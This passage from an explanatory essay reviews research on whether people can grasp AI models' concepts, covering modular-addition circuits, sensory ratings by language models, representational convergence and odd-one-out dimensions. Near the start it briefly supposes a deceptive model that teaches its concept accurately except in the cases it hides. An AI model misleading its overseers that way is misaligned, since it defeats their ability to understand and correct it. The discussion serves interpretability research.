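For example, a person might learn from a conversation that a model gives higher ratings to flowery language. The researchers would then check how well the person predicts which new answers the model will rate highly. If they can't compute the right value for a new case, they could measure whether the lesson helps the person with a task, such as winning more games of chess.

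This test doesn't require anyone to trust the teacher. That is useful because, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge, models often can't correctly explain their behavior, just as most native speakers of a language can't state its grammar. If a model gives a fluent but wrong account of its concept, the learner's predictions should be less accurate.

A high score may not show that a person has learned the concept. If a concept applies to one case in ten, a person who always answers "no" will be right 90 per cent of the time, so researchers should compare scores before and after the lesson and include enough cases where the answer is "yes". The learner may also have picked up a shortcut that works only on the test cases. A deceptive model could encourage this by teaching its concept accurately except in the cases it was hiding. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation is a poor tool when models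 may be deceptive and the stakes are high. They suggest that researchers could alter a model's internal activity while it explains the effects, and check its explanations against the actual effects.

These lessons are all hypothetical. The closest real experiment is the AlphaZero study, in which grandmasters learned from chess positions rather than from a conversation.

### Translation through mathematics

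People can sometimes describe a network's method in mathematics when they can't in everyday language. Nanda, Chan and colleagues gave the best-known example in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023). They trained a small transformer on *modular addition*, in which numbers wrap around as they do on a 12-hour clock, where 7 + 8 = 3. Their network used 113 numbers instead of 12. It saw about 30 per cent of the possible sums in training and eventually learned to do the rest.

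The researchers noticed that the network's internal numbers rose and fell in regular waves, and worked out that it was adding by rotating around circles. On a clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is at 210 degrees and 8 is at 240. Adding them gives 450 degrees, or one full turn plus 90 degrees, which is 3 o'clock.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine and combines them in a way that approximates two formulas from school trigonometry:

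cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a × cos b + cos a × sin b

For 210 and 240 degrees, the first gives 0.433 − 0.433 = 0 and the second gives 0.25 + 0.75 = 1. These are the cosine and sine of 90 degrees.

The network then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of a + b − c, which is largest when c is correct. On the clock, the correct answer, 3, scores 1, but 2 and 4 still score 0.87. With 113 numbers on the circle, the nearest wrong answers would score more than 0.998.

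To separate them, the network uses several circles with different step sizes. We can add a second clock on which each hour is 150 degrees. Now 7 is at 330 degrees and 8 is at 120, which again add up to 90 after a full turn, and 3 is at 90 degrees as before. But 2 and 4 are now at 300 and 240 degrees, and each scores −0.87. When we add the scores from both clocks, 3 gets 2 points, 2 and 4 get none, and the next highest are 1 and 5 with 1 point each. The main network in the study used five circles. Removing them ruined its performance, while removing everything else did not.

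*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that some networks with a slightly different design add in another way, by taking the average of the two points. Halfway between 7 and 8 is a point in the direction of 225 degrees. Halfway between 1 and 2, which also add up to 3, is a point in the opposite direction, at 45 degrees. Each answer corresponds to two opposite directions, like facing slices of a pizza. This method works poorly for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 6 and 12, because their midpoint is the centre and has no direction. Other circles can make up for this, but someone who expected every network to use the first method would be wrong about which sums are difficult for these networks.

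McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the two methods are versions of one more abstract procedure. So even for this tiny task, what people should learn depends on how much detail they want. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think this is true in general, and quote the researcher Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that people can only interpret a network at a given scale of precision.

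### Following the steps and having the concept

A reader who has followed the clock example can predict that removing the second clock would leave 2 and 4 almost level with 3, so any mistakes would tend to be off by one hour. They could also add numbers with a protractor. But most readers would have to work through the steps each time. In Richardson's terms, they know what the network's numbers mean but may not be able to think with them directly.

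Practice can often close this gap. Children learning to tell the time count the hours around the dial, and later they see without counting that eight hours after 7 o'clock is 3 o'clock. A child who still counts seems to have some grasp of the concept, though something does seem to change when the counting stops.

Modular addition is an easy case, though. Mathematicians understood rotation and trigonometry centuries before anyone trained a network, so the researchers didn't have to learn a new concept to recognise what the network was doing. The explanation is also short enough to keep in mind all at once. Edward's child might be able to follow each move of the checkmate and still not see why every defence fails, because that requires keeping track of many possibilities together.

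An explanation of a large language model could have the same problem on a much greater scale. It could involve thousands of features that are each easy to understand but whose combined effect nobody can picture. People could still use a computer to keep track of the features, check any step and work out what the model would do in a particular case. This might count as understanding if the standard allows tools. But people would have trouble guessing which cases to check, so a dangerous behaviour could remain hidden even if they could explain every part of the model.

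## How much models without bodies know about the sensory world

According to the acquisition claim, a learner needs a body to acquire human concepts. Researchers can test this by asking language models questions that psychologists have already asked people, such as how much a person experiences a flower by smelling it.

The answers are much weaker evidence of whether people can understand a model. A model that badly misjudges how much people use their feet when dancing lacks some human knowledge, but it doesn't necessarily have an alien concept of dancing instead.

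### Rating the same words as people

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) compared people with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini, using about 4,442 English words and two published sets of human ratings. In the Glasgow Norms, 829 people rated words on seven non-sensorimotor scales, such as how good, exciting or easy to imagine something is. In the Lancaster Norms, 3,500 people rated how much they experience things through six senses (the usual five plus sensations from inside the body) and through actions of five body parts, such as the hands or torso.

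The models received nearly the same instructions as the people. When asked how much they experienced something, the models kept replying that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues instead asked how much "human beings" experience it. A model's score therefore measures how well the model predicts what people say about their own experience.

People disagree with one another too, so Xu and colleagues checked whether models agreed with individual people less than other people did. Each comparison paired one model with one scale. They found no sign of lower agreement in 16 of 28 comparisons on the non-sensorimotor scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales, and 2 of 20 on the movement scales. Those six sensory and movement comparisons all involved GPT-4.

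An earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023), gives some of the correlations between the models' ratings and average human ratings. A correlation is 1 if two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations for how good or bad a thing is were above 0.90 for both OpenAI models. For actions of the foot and leg, the correlation was 0.38 for GPT-3.5 and 0.58 for GPT-4.

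Xu and colleagues also compared which words were close to one another across several scales combined. For example, pasta and roses both have a strong smell, but people's ratings put pasta closer to noodles. On this measure, the two OpenAI models' ratings matched people's almost as well for the senses as for non-sensorimotor matters, with a difference of about 0.02. For movement, the difference was about 0.21. The Google models did worse on both the senses and movement than on non-sensorimotor matters, by about 0.23. All four models were therefore weak on movement, but the sensory gap depended heavily on the model.

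Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the weakness on movement. People may seldom describe their movements in writing, or concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. These results fit both explanations, but only the second supports the acquisition claim.

The results also don't show whether PaLM has an alien concept of movement or lacks one. Its ratings for movement had almost no relation to those of individual people, which could happen if it had a strange but consistent concept or if it were producing more or less arbitrary numbers. The second seems more likely, since PaLM returned no ratings for some lists of words.

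Newer models have come closer to people in how they rate the sensory qualities of words. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) had 21 models rate 751 nouns on 14 scales, five of them sensory. On the sensory scales, the average correlation with people's ratings was 0.87 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.89 for Gemini 3 Flash. Size made a large difference. In Google's Gemma 3 family of small models, the correlation rose from −0.09 with 4 billion parameters to 0.70 with 27 billion.

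The only movement scale in this study, self-motion, did not follow the same pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.12 on it, while the far smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 0.69. The larger model is unlikely to have learned so much less about movement. It may have interpreted the question differently from the people who answered it. If so, a single scale is a poor measure of what a model has learned about bodies.

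### Colour wheels and pitch spirals

A model could represent "red" as a visual word without representing red as closer to orange than to green. According to Chlapanis and colleagues, Abdou and colleagues showed in 2021 that language models can recover some of the similarities between colours from text alone.

Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, extended the question to other senses. They ask the reader to imagine an expedition to a planet whose inhabitants have vanished, leaving only a huge archive of text, and to consider how much the visitors could learn about what the inhabitants perceived. A language model is in a similar position when it learns about people from text.

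GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were asked to rate the similarity of pairs of stimuli from 0 to 1. The models received descriptions, not the stimuli themselves. A colour, for example, was given as its web design code, such as #FF0000 for pure red. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples.

The models' best correlations with human judgments were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness and 0.89 for colour. They were lower for spoken consonants (0.57), taste (0.54) and the sounds of musical instruments (0.42). A low correlation doesn't always mean that the model did badly, because people can disagree too. When Marjieh and colleagues split their human raters into two groups, the correlation between the groups' ratings of consonants was only 0.46.

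Researchers used the models' similarity ratings to map the stimuli, placing those rated more alike closer together. GPT-4's ratings of colours produced the colour wheel. The map for pitch was a spiral that completes one turn every octave (12 semitones), because the models, like many Western listeners, rated notes an octave apart as especially alike.

Part of this success probably comes from the descriptions. A colour code gives the amounts of red, green and blue to mix, so a model can partly estimate how similar two colours are by comparing numbers. The names "clarinet" and "oboe" contain no such numbers, which may be why the models did worse on instruments. But comparing numbers can't fully explain the octave result. Notes 12 semitones apart are further apart than notes 11 semitones apart, yet people hear them as more alike, and a model must have learned that from text.

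Language also affected how GPT-4 divided up colours. Russian has separate everyday words for darker blue (*sinij*) and lighter blue (*goluboj*). When Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT-4 in Russian to name 330 colours, it used both words. Its most common answer was *sinij* for 18 colours and *goluboj* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for Russian speakers. Some of its English answers were less like people's. It favoured "turquoise" for 46 colours, while people did so for only 15. GPT-4's category therefore differs from the human one, but anyone can see how by looking at the 46 colours.

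A later paper, *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations*, is about how strongly people link a concept to a particular colour. People can judge this even for concepts that have no typical colour.

These results count against a strong acquisition claim, because models can evidently learn much of the structure of human perception from text. They don't show that a model experiences seeing red.

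### What people blind from birth know

People born blind also learn about colour without seeing it. The philosopher John Locke thought they could not really understand it. He imagined a blind person who learns that marigolds are yellow and thinks "yellow" describes how marigolds feel.

Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019), in *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, asked 20 people blind from birth and 20 sighted people to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles. They compared how often each group put the same two animals together. The correlation between the groups was 0.81 when they sorted by shape and 0.77 by skin texture, but only 0.35 by colour.

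Kim, Elli and Bedny conclude that blind people mainly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. They can infer that a crow has feathers because it is a bird, but not that it is black. If they learned about appearance by remembering what sighted people tell them, they should have known most about colour, which sighted people found much the easiest of the three to put into words.

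The disagreements were often about fine distinctions. When sorting animals by skin texture, only the sighted participants put the hippo, rhino, elephant and pig in a separate group. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* gives another example from the same research. Blind and sighted people both judged elephants and rhinos to be larger than bears and cows, but only sighted people judged bears to be larger than cows.

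Blind people know more about how colour works than these results suggest. In a later study by Marina Bedny's group, people born blind understood, as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why (National Eye Institute, 2021). Half of the blind participants called bananas yellow, compared with all of the sighted ones. Blind people could also reason about the colours of new objects from the objects' category alone, according to Barratt's summary for the British Psychological Society.

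Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked 19 people blind from birth, 59 sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various objects were likely to have. The objects came in 30 pairs of similar shape. In each pair, bright colours help only one object do its job, as with a fairy tale book and an instruction manual, or fruit candies and painkillers.

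Blind participants, sighted participants and GPT-4 all gave more colours to the objects that benefit from them. One blind participant explained that fairy tale books are for children and that colours grab a child's attention. Sighted participants tended to mention books they owned. GPT-4 explained its answer about instruction manuals by describing "most I've seen", although it had presumably never seen one.

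Individual sighted people's answers had an average correlation of 0.72 with those of a separate sighted group, and the figure for blind people was 0.59. GPT-4's answers had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of individuals in either group. When Hauptman and colleagues looked only at the difference in colours within each pair, GPT-4's correlation was 0.60 with blind people but 0.23 with sighted people, which is too low to rule out chance. This might mean that learners who depend on language make similar guesses, but 30 pairs are too few to put much weight on the difference.

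GPT-4 and blind people also seem to get different things right. GPT-4 correctly named the colours of aardvarks and axolotls, arbitrary facts that a person would have to memorise. But its estimate for scrapbooking tape was so odd that Hauptman and colleagues left it off their graphs. They suggest that people reason from an object's purpose, whereas GPT-4 may rely more on the huge amount of text it was trained on.

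Experience still affects blind people's concepts. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018) found in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* that people blind from an early age also thought of red as heavier than yellow, but less strongly than sighted people did. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind people produced fewer silent gestures than sighted people for animals and for objects too big to handle, but about as many for objects people can pick up and use.

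Sighted people can still make sense of blind people's concepts. When blind participants sorted animals by colour, their piles slightly reflected the evolutionary relationships between species, while sighted participants' piles did not. Sighted researchers could discover this by comparing the piles with a family tree. So two groups can form a concept from different experience and disagree about many cases, yet work out how the other group applies it.

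The comparison with models is limited because blind people have bodies and share most of their lives with sighted people. People can also disagree for reasons other than whether they can see. *Neural specialization for ‘visual’ concepts emerges in the absence of vision* found that blind and sighted people disagreed most about which birds are alike. It notes that experts and people who live close to nature judge animals more by behaviour and habitat than by looks. A sighted ornithologist might therefore disagree with other sighted people too.

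### Abstract words

Lakoff and Johnson argue that people build abstract concepts on bodily ones. If they are right, models without bodies should also have trouble with words such as "justice". Chlapanis and colleagues tested this by repeating two experiments in which people had listed whatever properties came to mind.

In the first experiment, participants had given four properties for each of nearly 300 abstract nouns. The instructions offered "hug, friends, joy, sun" as an example for "sympathy". These illustrate the four categories that the researchers used:

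- *Sensorimotor*: something people can sense, such as a hug.
- *Social*: a relationship or interaction between people, such as friends.
- *Internal state and emotion*: a feeling or other mental state, such as joy.
- *Verbal association*: a related word or abstract idea, such as sun.

Chlapanis and colleagues gave 21 models the same task and had another language model sort the answers into categories. Among people, 32.5 per cent of answers concerned internal states and emotions, and 26 per cent were verbal associations. For GPT-5.4, 13.5 per cent concerned internal states and emotions, and 44.7 per cent were verbal associations. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro gave even more verbal associations.

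They also checked whether models and people used each category for the same words. For instance, if people mention feelings often for "guilt" and rarely for "theory", a model should do the same. The best model had an average correlation of 0.38 with people, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In the second experiment, which asked for five clues to help a partner guess a word, the best model's correlation with people was 0.37 for abstract words, compared with 0.92 between two groups of people.

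Larger models did no better. The 27-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 had the lowest score in the first experiment, 0.20, while the 4-billion-parameter version scored 0.27. The models' answers were also much more similar to each other than to people's.

The first experiment used German words for the human participants and English translations for the models, so some of the gap could come from differences between the languages. But the second experiment used English throughout and produced nearly the same result, so those differences can't be the main explanation.

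When Chlapanis and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write the first things an ordinary person would think of, its score rose only from 0.27 to 0.34. Asking models to recall personal experiences lowered their scores. The researchers also tested two small models before the extra training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. One, Qwen3 8B, scored 0.45 before that training and 0.36 after it. Some of the gap therefore seems to come from how developers train assistants to answer, rather than from the lack of a body.

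Chlapanis and colleagues' own figures give reason to doubt their claim that the gap is specific to abstract concepts. On concrete words, the models scored between 0.36 and 0.53, better than on abstract words but far below the 0.92 that people reached. For abstract words, the models mentioned physical things about as often as people did, though not for the same words. Lakoff and Johnson's theory would lead us to expect fewer mentions. The models did clearly leave out feelings.

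The gap is also easy to describe, since models list related words where people list feelings. Every answer is an ordinary word, so the experiments provide no evidence of a concept that people couldn't understand.

### Having a feature without using it

The same models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate how strongly a word relates to emotion, colour, morality and so on. In this task, described earlier, the best model's average correlation with human ratings was 0.76, while two groups of people would correlate with each other at about 0.87. Even on 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models averaged 78 per cent of the human level for ratings and 32 per cent for listing properties.

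To see whether the missing information was present inside the models, Chlapanis and colleagues used sparse autoencoders on two versions of Gemma 3, with 4 and 12 billion parameters. They wrote ten riddle-like sentences for each of 425 nouns, with each sentence stopping just before the noun. One sentence for "surprise", for example, was about a birthday party. They recorded which features were active where the sentence stopped and kept those active for at least five nouns of the same type.

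They then measured how strongly each remaining feature responded to the 751 nouns that people had rated. For most scales, the best feature's correlation with human ratings was between 0.6 and 0.8. Some features tracked people's ratings better than the model's own answers did. Choosing the best of many features inflates these figures a little, but chance is unlikely to produce correlations this high across so many words. One feature responded to emotional and motivational states, and another to food and taste, but some features were also active for words outside their category.

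A model can have a working feature for emotion and still leave emotions out of its answers, because a stronger influence can outweigh it. Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model is choosing between "law" and "anger" as a property of justice. It gives each word a score, and each additional point makes a word about 2.7 times as likely relative to the other. If the model's habit of writing "law" near "justice" adds 4 points to "law", and the emotion feature adds 2 points to "anger", "law" is about 7 times as likely as "anger".

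If someone instead asks the model to rate how strongly justice relates to emotion on a scale from 1 to 7, "law" is no longer a sensible answer, and the emotion feature can largely determine the model's rating. People can show the same pattern. Someone might agree at once that a wedding has a smell but never mention it when describing one.

In the example, an intervention that increased the feature's contribution from 2 points to 5 would make "anger" the more likely word. When Chlapanis and colleagues strengthened such features in the smaller Gemma model, the share of answers about internal states rose by 9.4 percentage points and the share of social answers by 14.7. This shows that the features can affect what the model writes, but it doesn't show how much they normally affect it. Chlapanis and colleagues treat the experiment only as a check that they had labelled the features sensibly.

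A model's unusual behaviour is weak evidence that its concepts are unusual. These models wrote about abstract words in a way that people don't, yet they contained features that people could recognise. However, the search would not have found unfamiliar features, because it started from human categories and kept only what matched them.

### Adding cameras and robot bodies

If missing senses cause the gaps, giving a model images should help most with visual concepts. Xu and colleagues found this pattern. They treated GPT-4 and Gemini as trained on images, and GPT-3.5 and PaLM as trained only on text. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, the correlation with people rose from 0.27 to 0.76 for vision and from 0.26 to 0.91 for how easy a thing is to imagine.

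Agreement generally improved more on scales that were closely linked to vision in people's ratings. This link accounted for about 70 per cent of the variation in improvement between the OpenAI models and 26 per cent between the Google ones. Touch improved as well, perhaps because how a thing looks is a good guide to how it feels.

But GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the older models was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch (0.16) or taste (0.16), though training on pictures should hardly help with pitch or taste. They think better training on text is the likelier cause. It isn't even clear that GPT-4 was trained on images, since Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as trained only on text. OpenAI's secrecy about GPT-4's training makes this hard to settle.

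Chlapanis and colleagues made a closer comparison using Qwen3, which comes in text-only versions and versions that also process images. The versions that process images did worse. Among models with 8 billion parameters, the text-only model's ratings on the sensory scales had an average correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings, compared with 0.30 for the model that processes images. The gap for abstract words didn't narrow either. The text-only result shows that a model can rate sensory words well without images, but the comparison doesn't show that images do harm, because the versions may differ in other parts of their training.

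Images also leave out much of sensory experience. *FoodSense (2026)* tested how well models could predict people's ratings of a food's taste, smell, texture and sound from photographs. Even a model trained for the task reached a correlation of only 0.37 with those ratings. Sound was among the hardest to predict, and people also agreed less about it.

Giving a model a robot body would be a better test of the weakness on movement. Xu and colleagues suggest combining language models with sensors and robotics, and point to RT-2, a model that connects images and language to a robot's actions. A convincing experiment would train one copy of a model on a robot's movements and another on the same amount of additional text, then compare their ratings for actions of the hands and legs. If only the first copy improved, that would be good evidence for the acquisition claim.

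A model with a robot's body might also form concepts that people don't have. A robot with wheels and an infrared sensor would benefit from sorting floors by how they grip a tyre and reflect infrared light, and people have no everyday words for such categories. Engineers could measure both properties with the robot's own instruments, so they would have a good chance of identifying the categories.

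## Whether networks form the same categories as one another and as people

If the natural abstraction hypothesis is right, separately trained networks should sort things in much the same way as one another and as people. Psychologists study how people sort things by showing them three at a time and asking which is the odd one out. Researchers can give a network the same task, and unlike a rating from 1 to 7, the answer doesn't depend on how a network uses the scale.

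Suppose the three things are a lemon, a banana and a tennis ball. Many image networks can't answer questions, so Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, worked out a network's choice from its activations. For each pair of pictures, they multiplied the matching entries of the two activations and added the results. The pair with the highest total belongs together, and the remaining picture is the odd one out. Two systems might have these activations:

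| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Lemon | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Banana | (3, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Tennis ball | (0, 2) | (0, 3) |

System A scores the lemon and the banana at 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 9, the lemon and the ball at 2, and the banana and the ball at 0, so its odd one out is the ball. System B scores the same pairs at 1, 9 and 0, so its odd one out is the banana.

The systems disagree even though they make the same distinctions. In both, the first entry tracks whether something is a fruit and the second tracks whether it is round, but System A gives more weight to fruit. Agreement can also be misleading. If we replace the ball with a hammer, a system that sorts by fruit and one that sorts by colour will both pick the hammer. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) mentions a real example, a classifier that had learned to apply the word "wolf" to pictures with snow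 in the background. It would have agreed with people about most pictures of wolves.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a shared statistical model of reality, whatever kind of data they learn from. They called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In this analogy, photographs and sentences are both shadows of the same world, so a good enough learner should be able to infer the real things from either.

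Huh and colleagues analysed an idealised case in which a network learns how often things occur together. The similarity it assigns to two things, a and b, is then

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

plus a constant. P(a, b) is the probability of meeting both together, and P(a) × P(b) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. If dogs and leads appear together eight times as often as they would by coincidence, the result is log 8, or about 2.1. Any two networks that learned these ratios perfectly from the same world would assign the same similarities.

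To test the hypothesis, they gave image models 1,024 pictures from Wikipedia and gave language models the captions. For each item they found the ten items that a model treated as most similar, called its *nearest neighbours*, and checked how many of these an image model and a language model had in common. The score for two models A and B is the average over all items i of

|N_A(i) ∩ N_B(i)| / k

where N_A(i) is the set of i's k nearest neighbours in model A. If the models share three of an item's ten neighbours, that item scores 0.3. Huh and colleagues found that language models which were better at predicting text also agreed more with image models.

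The agreement was far from complete. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with one image model and one language model and got a score of 0.135, compared with about 0.01 expected by chance. The two models therefore shared, on average, between one and two neighbours out of ten. The researchers also tested 55 language models, including recent ones, and found that agreement with images no longer rose along with scores on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

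### Correcting for the size of the models

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger models can look more alike that are unrelated to what they have learned. First, some measures compare the whole pattern of similarities among items, and these give higher scores by chance when activations have more entries. Second, researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Larger models have more layers, so there are more comparisons that could produce a high score by chance.

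To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so that they no longer belonged to their pictures, and then repeated the whole comparison, including the search for the best layers. Any agreement that remained had to be accidental. They did this many times and found a threshold τ that accidental scores rarely exceed. The corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ)

where s is the original score, and it is set to zero if s is below τ. Suppose a small model scores 0.25 with a threshold of 0.14, and a large one scores 0.40 with a threshold of 0.31. The large model seems to agree with images much more, but both corrected scores are 0.13.

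Gröger and colleagues applied this to 204 pairs of image and language models. With centred kernel alignment, a common measure of the whole pattern, the correlation between a language model's ability and its agreement with image models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With measures of shared neighbours, it stayed near 0.85. They propose replacing the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, in which networks converge on which things are near one another but not on how far apart they are. They call this a refinement, since models with the same distances would also have the same neighbours.

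Later papers dispute both halves of this result. Koepke and colleagues looked for neighbours among 15 million items instead of 1,024, and the agreement between image and language models on an item's ten nearest neighbours fell from 0.135 to 0.008. With so many candidates, an image model can match a car to another in the same pose, while a language model matches the car's caption to one about the same make. Image models still agreed well with each other, as did language models, with scores between 0.35 and 0.62. Agreement between images and text also held steady when Koepke and colleagues counted the nearest 1 per cent of items as neighbours. They conclude that image and language models share broad categories but arrange the details differently.

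Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, attribute at least part of that collapse to the change of scale, because the ten nearest items out of 15 million are far more alike than the ten nearest out of 1,024. They also argue that Gröger and colleagues' correction can remove a real trend. For one family of language models, the correction turned a correlation of 0.68 between size and agreement into −0.85, and Shi and colleagues could predict the drop from each model's activations without comparing it with another model. The trend kept its direction when they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match. So it remains open whether networks are converging on the whole pattern.

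*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) tries to show that some large-scale structure does converge. The researchers joined all the items in each model into one network with the shortest possible total length, then compared which items were linked. Agreement about the links survived the correction and rose with the models' ability, but it weakened when the links also had to have similar lengths. Shi and colleagues found that about 88 per cent of the shared links joined an item to its nearest neighbour, so the test mostly repeats the neighbour comparison.

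How well one system's concepts can be translated into another's depends on which of these accounts is right. If all distances matched between two systems, a translator could align them like two maps of the same city and find the counterpart of any point. If only neighbours match, a translator can still explain a concept by giving examples, but can't rely on how far it extends. If the systems share only broad categories, a translator can say that a representation concerns cars, but may be unable to say what it distinguishes among them.

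The last possibility is a particular problem for people who describe image networks in words. Koepke and colleagues tested captions of up to 500 words and found that agreement between images and text stopped improving at 100 to 250 words. A more detailed description may therefore still not convey how an image network arranges similar things.

### The dimensions behind people's and networks' choices

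None of these comparisons directly involves people, and a similarity score doesn't show what two systems agree about. To find out, researchers look for a short list of *dimensions* that predicts a system's odd-one-out choices. Each object receives a weight of zero or more on every dimension, and the similarity s of two objects is the sum of the products of their weights, as in the lemon example. The predicted probability that the system pairs objects i and j, and leaves out k, is

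e^s(i,j) / (e^s(i,j) + e^s(i,k) + e^s(j,k))

If the three similarities are 2, 1 and 0, this gives a probability of 0.67 for the most similar pair. A computer adjusts the weights until the predictions fit the choices. Nobody names the dimensions beforehand. Afterward, people look at the objects with the highest weights on each dimension and try to say what those objects share.

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues did this with 4.7 million human choices about 1,854 objects and 20 million choices computed from VGG-16, a network trained to classify photographs. They needed 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Raters found it unclear what five of the human dimensions and six of the network's were about. The kinds of dimension differed much more than their number or clarity. Most human dimensions concerned what a thing is, such as food or an animal, while many of the network's concerned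 how it looks, such as round, green or stringy, or mixed the two. Four other networks also relied more on appearance than people did.

A network dimension that raters could name did not always match the human dimension of the same name. The network's "animal" dimension closely resembled the human one, but it gave very low weights to some pictures of animals and high weights to cages and wire mesh. Its "string" dimension included things that were not string-like, perhaps because they were thin and curved. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim attached a small M to *sentiment* to mark this kind of difference. People can find the mismatch by looking at the pictures on which the two dimensions disagree, and can then describe the network's dimension more accurately.

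In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) asked two chatbots the odd-one-out question directly. ChatGPT-3.5 read the objects' names and short descriptions, and Gemini Pro Vision saw photographs. The researchers kept 66 dimensions for each model, to match the 66 derived from people's choices. A single label clearly explained 60 of ChatGPT's dimensions, 57 of Gemini's and 62 of the human ones. Four human dimensions were therefore hard to name, so a dimension without an obvious name isn't necessarily foreign to people.

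Most of the differences involved familiar concepts. Only people had dimensions such as white, red, black, tubular and spherical, while only the models had dimensions such as vegetables, headwear, livestock and frozen treats. People have these concepts too, but they tend to treat vegetables as food when they compare objects. Gemini also split some human dimensions and merged others. For instance, it had a dimension for insects where people had separate ones for animals and disgusting things.

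These dimensions describe the chatbots' answers, which may differ from their internal representations. Du and colleagues could check this in two models whose activations are public. The similarities based on Llama 3.1's answers correlated at 0.55 with those based on its activations. For Qwen2-VL, which also processes images, the correlation was only 0.38. Qwen2-VL's answers matched human similarities much better than its activations did (0.70 against 0.42). A model trained on a lot of human writing may be able to sort objects as people would without arranging them that way internally.

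The 66 dimensions also miss some regularities in Gemini's choices. They predicted 63.4 per cent of those choices, but Gemini was consistent enough across trials that a perfect account could have predicted about 73.8 per cent. The gap was smaller for people, at 64.1 and 67.2 per cent. The regularities missed in Gemini may be ordinary preferences that apply to only a few objects, but they could also include an unfamiliar distinction.

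### Dimensions that only some networks have

Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) provide the strongest evidence that networks rely on things people can't name. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, they compared 162 image networks. They summarised each network with 50 dimensions, based on the similarities between its representations of 22,248 pictures of objects, and measured how consistently each dimension reappeared in the other networks. They then showed people the 64 pictures with the highest weights on each of 1,059 representative dimensions and asked whether the pictures shared a kind of object, an appearance, both or neither.

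People answered "neither" for 4 per cent of the dimensions that networks shared most widely, and for 78 per cent of those that hardly any other network had. The widely shared dimensions were also better at predicting people's odd-one-out choices and the activity of nerve cells in the macaque visual system.

This supports part of the natural abstraction hypothesis, since the categories that many networks find are mostly ones that people recognise. But removing an unshared dimension damaged the account of which pictures a network treats as similar about as much, on average, as removing a shared one. A description that uses only the nameable dimensions would therefore miss a large part of how a network arranges pictures.

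The results give less support to the idea that better networks converge. A network's size and its accuracy at classifying photographs had no clear relationship with how widely other networks shared its dimensions. The choice of training pictures also made little difference in most comparisons. The exception was a separate analysis of four networks that differed only in their training pictures. The one trained only on faces had the least in common with other networks, which fits Wentworth's reply that narrow learners may use few of the natural abstractions.

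The 78 per cent figure doesn't show how many concepts are beyond human understanding, because the raters saw each set of pictures without any teaching and without low-weight pictures for comparison. The method can also produce dimensions that aren't single concepts. It builds similarities by adding up dimensions that can't be negative, and Mahner and colleagues note that it can't recover features that a network stores in overlapping form. A dimension that combines half of one feature with a third of another would look meaningless to anyone, even if both features were ordinary.

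### Useful patterns that people don't notice

Networks can also classify pictures correctly using details that people overlook. The best evidence comes from adversarial examples, which are pictures changed slightly so that networks misclassify them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that these changes often contain real information about the category the network assigns. Researchers had at first tended to regard the errors as simple malfunctions.

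Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, such as cats, dogs, frogs and ships. It had five steps:

1. They trained a network on the photographs in the usual way.
2. For each training photograph, they chose a category at random and changed the pixels very slightly until the network gave that category as its answer. A photograph of a dog might now produce the answer "cat", although it still looked like a dog.
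3. They labelled the altered photograph with the network's answer, so the dog became a "cat". To a person, nearly all the labels in the new collection looked wrong.
4. They trained a second network from scratch on the altered photographs and their new labels.
5. They tested the second network on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

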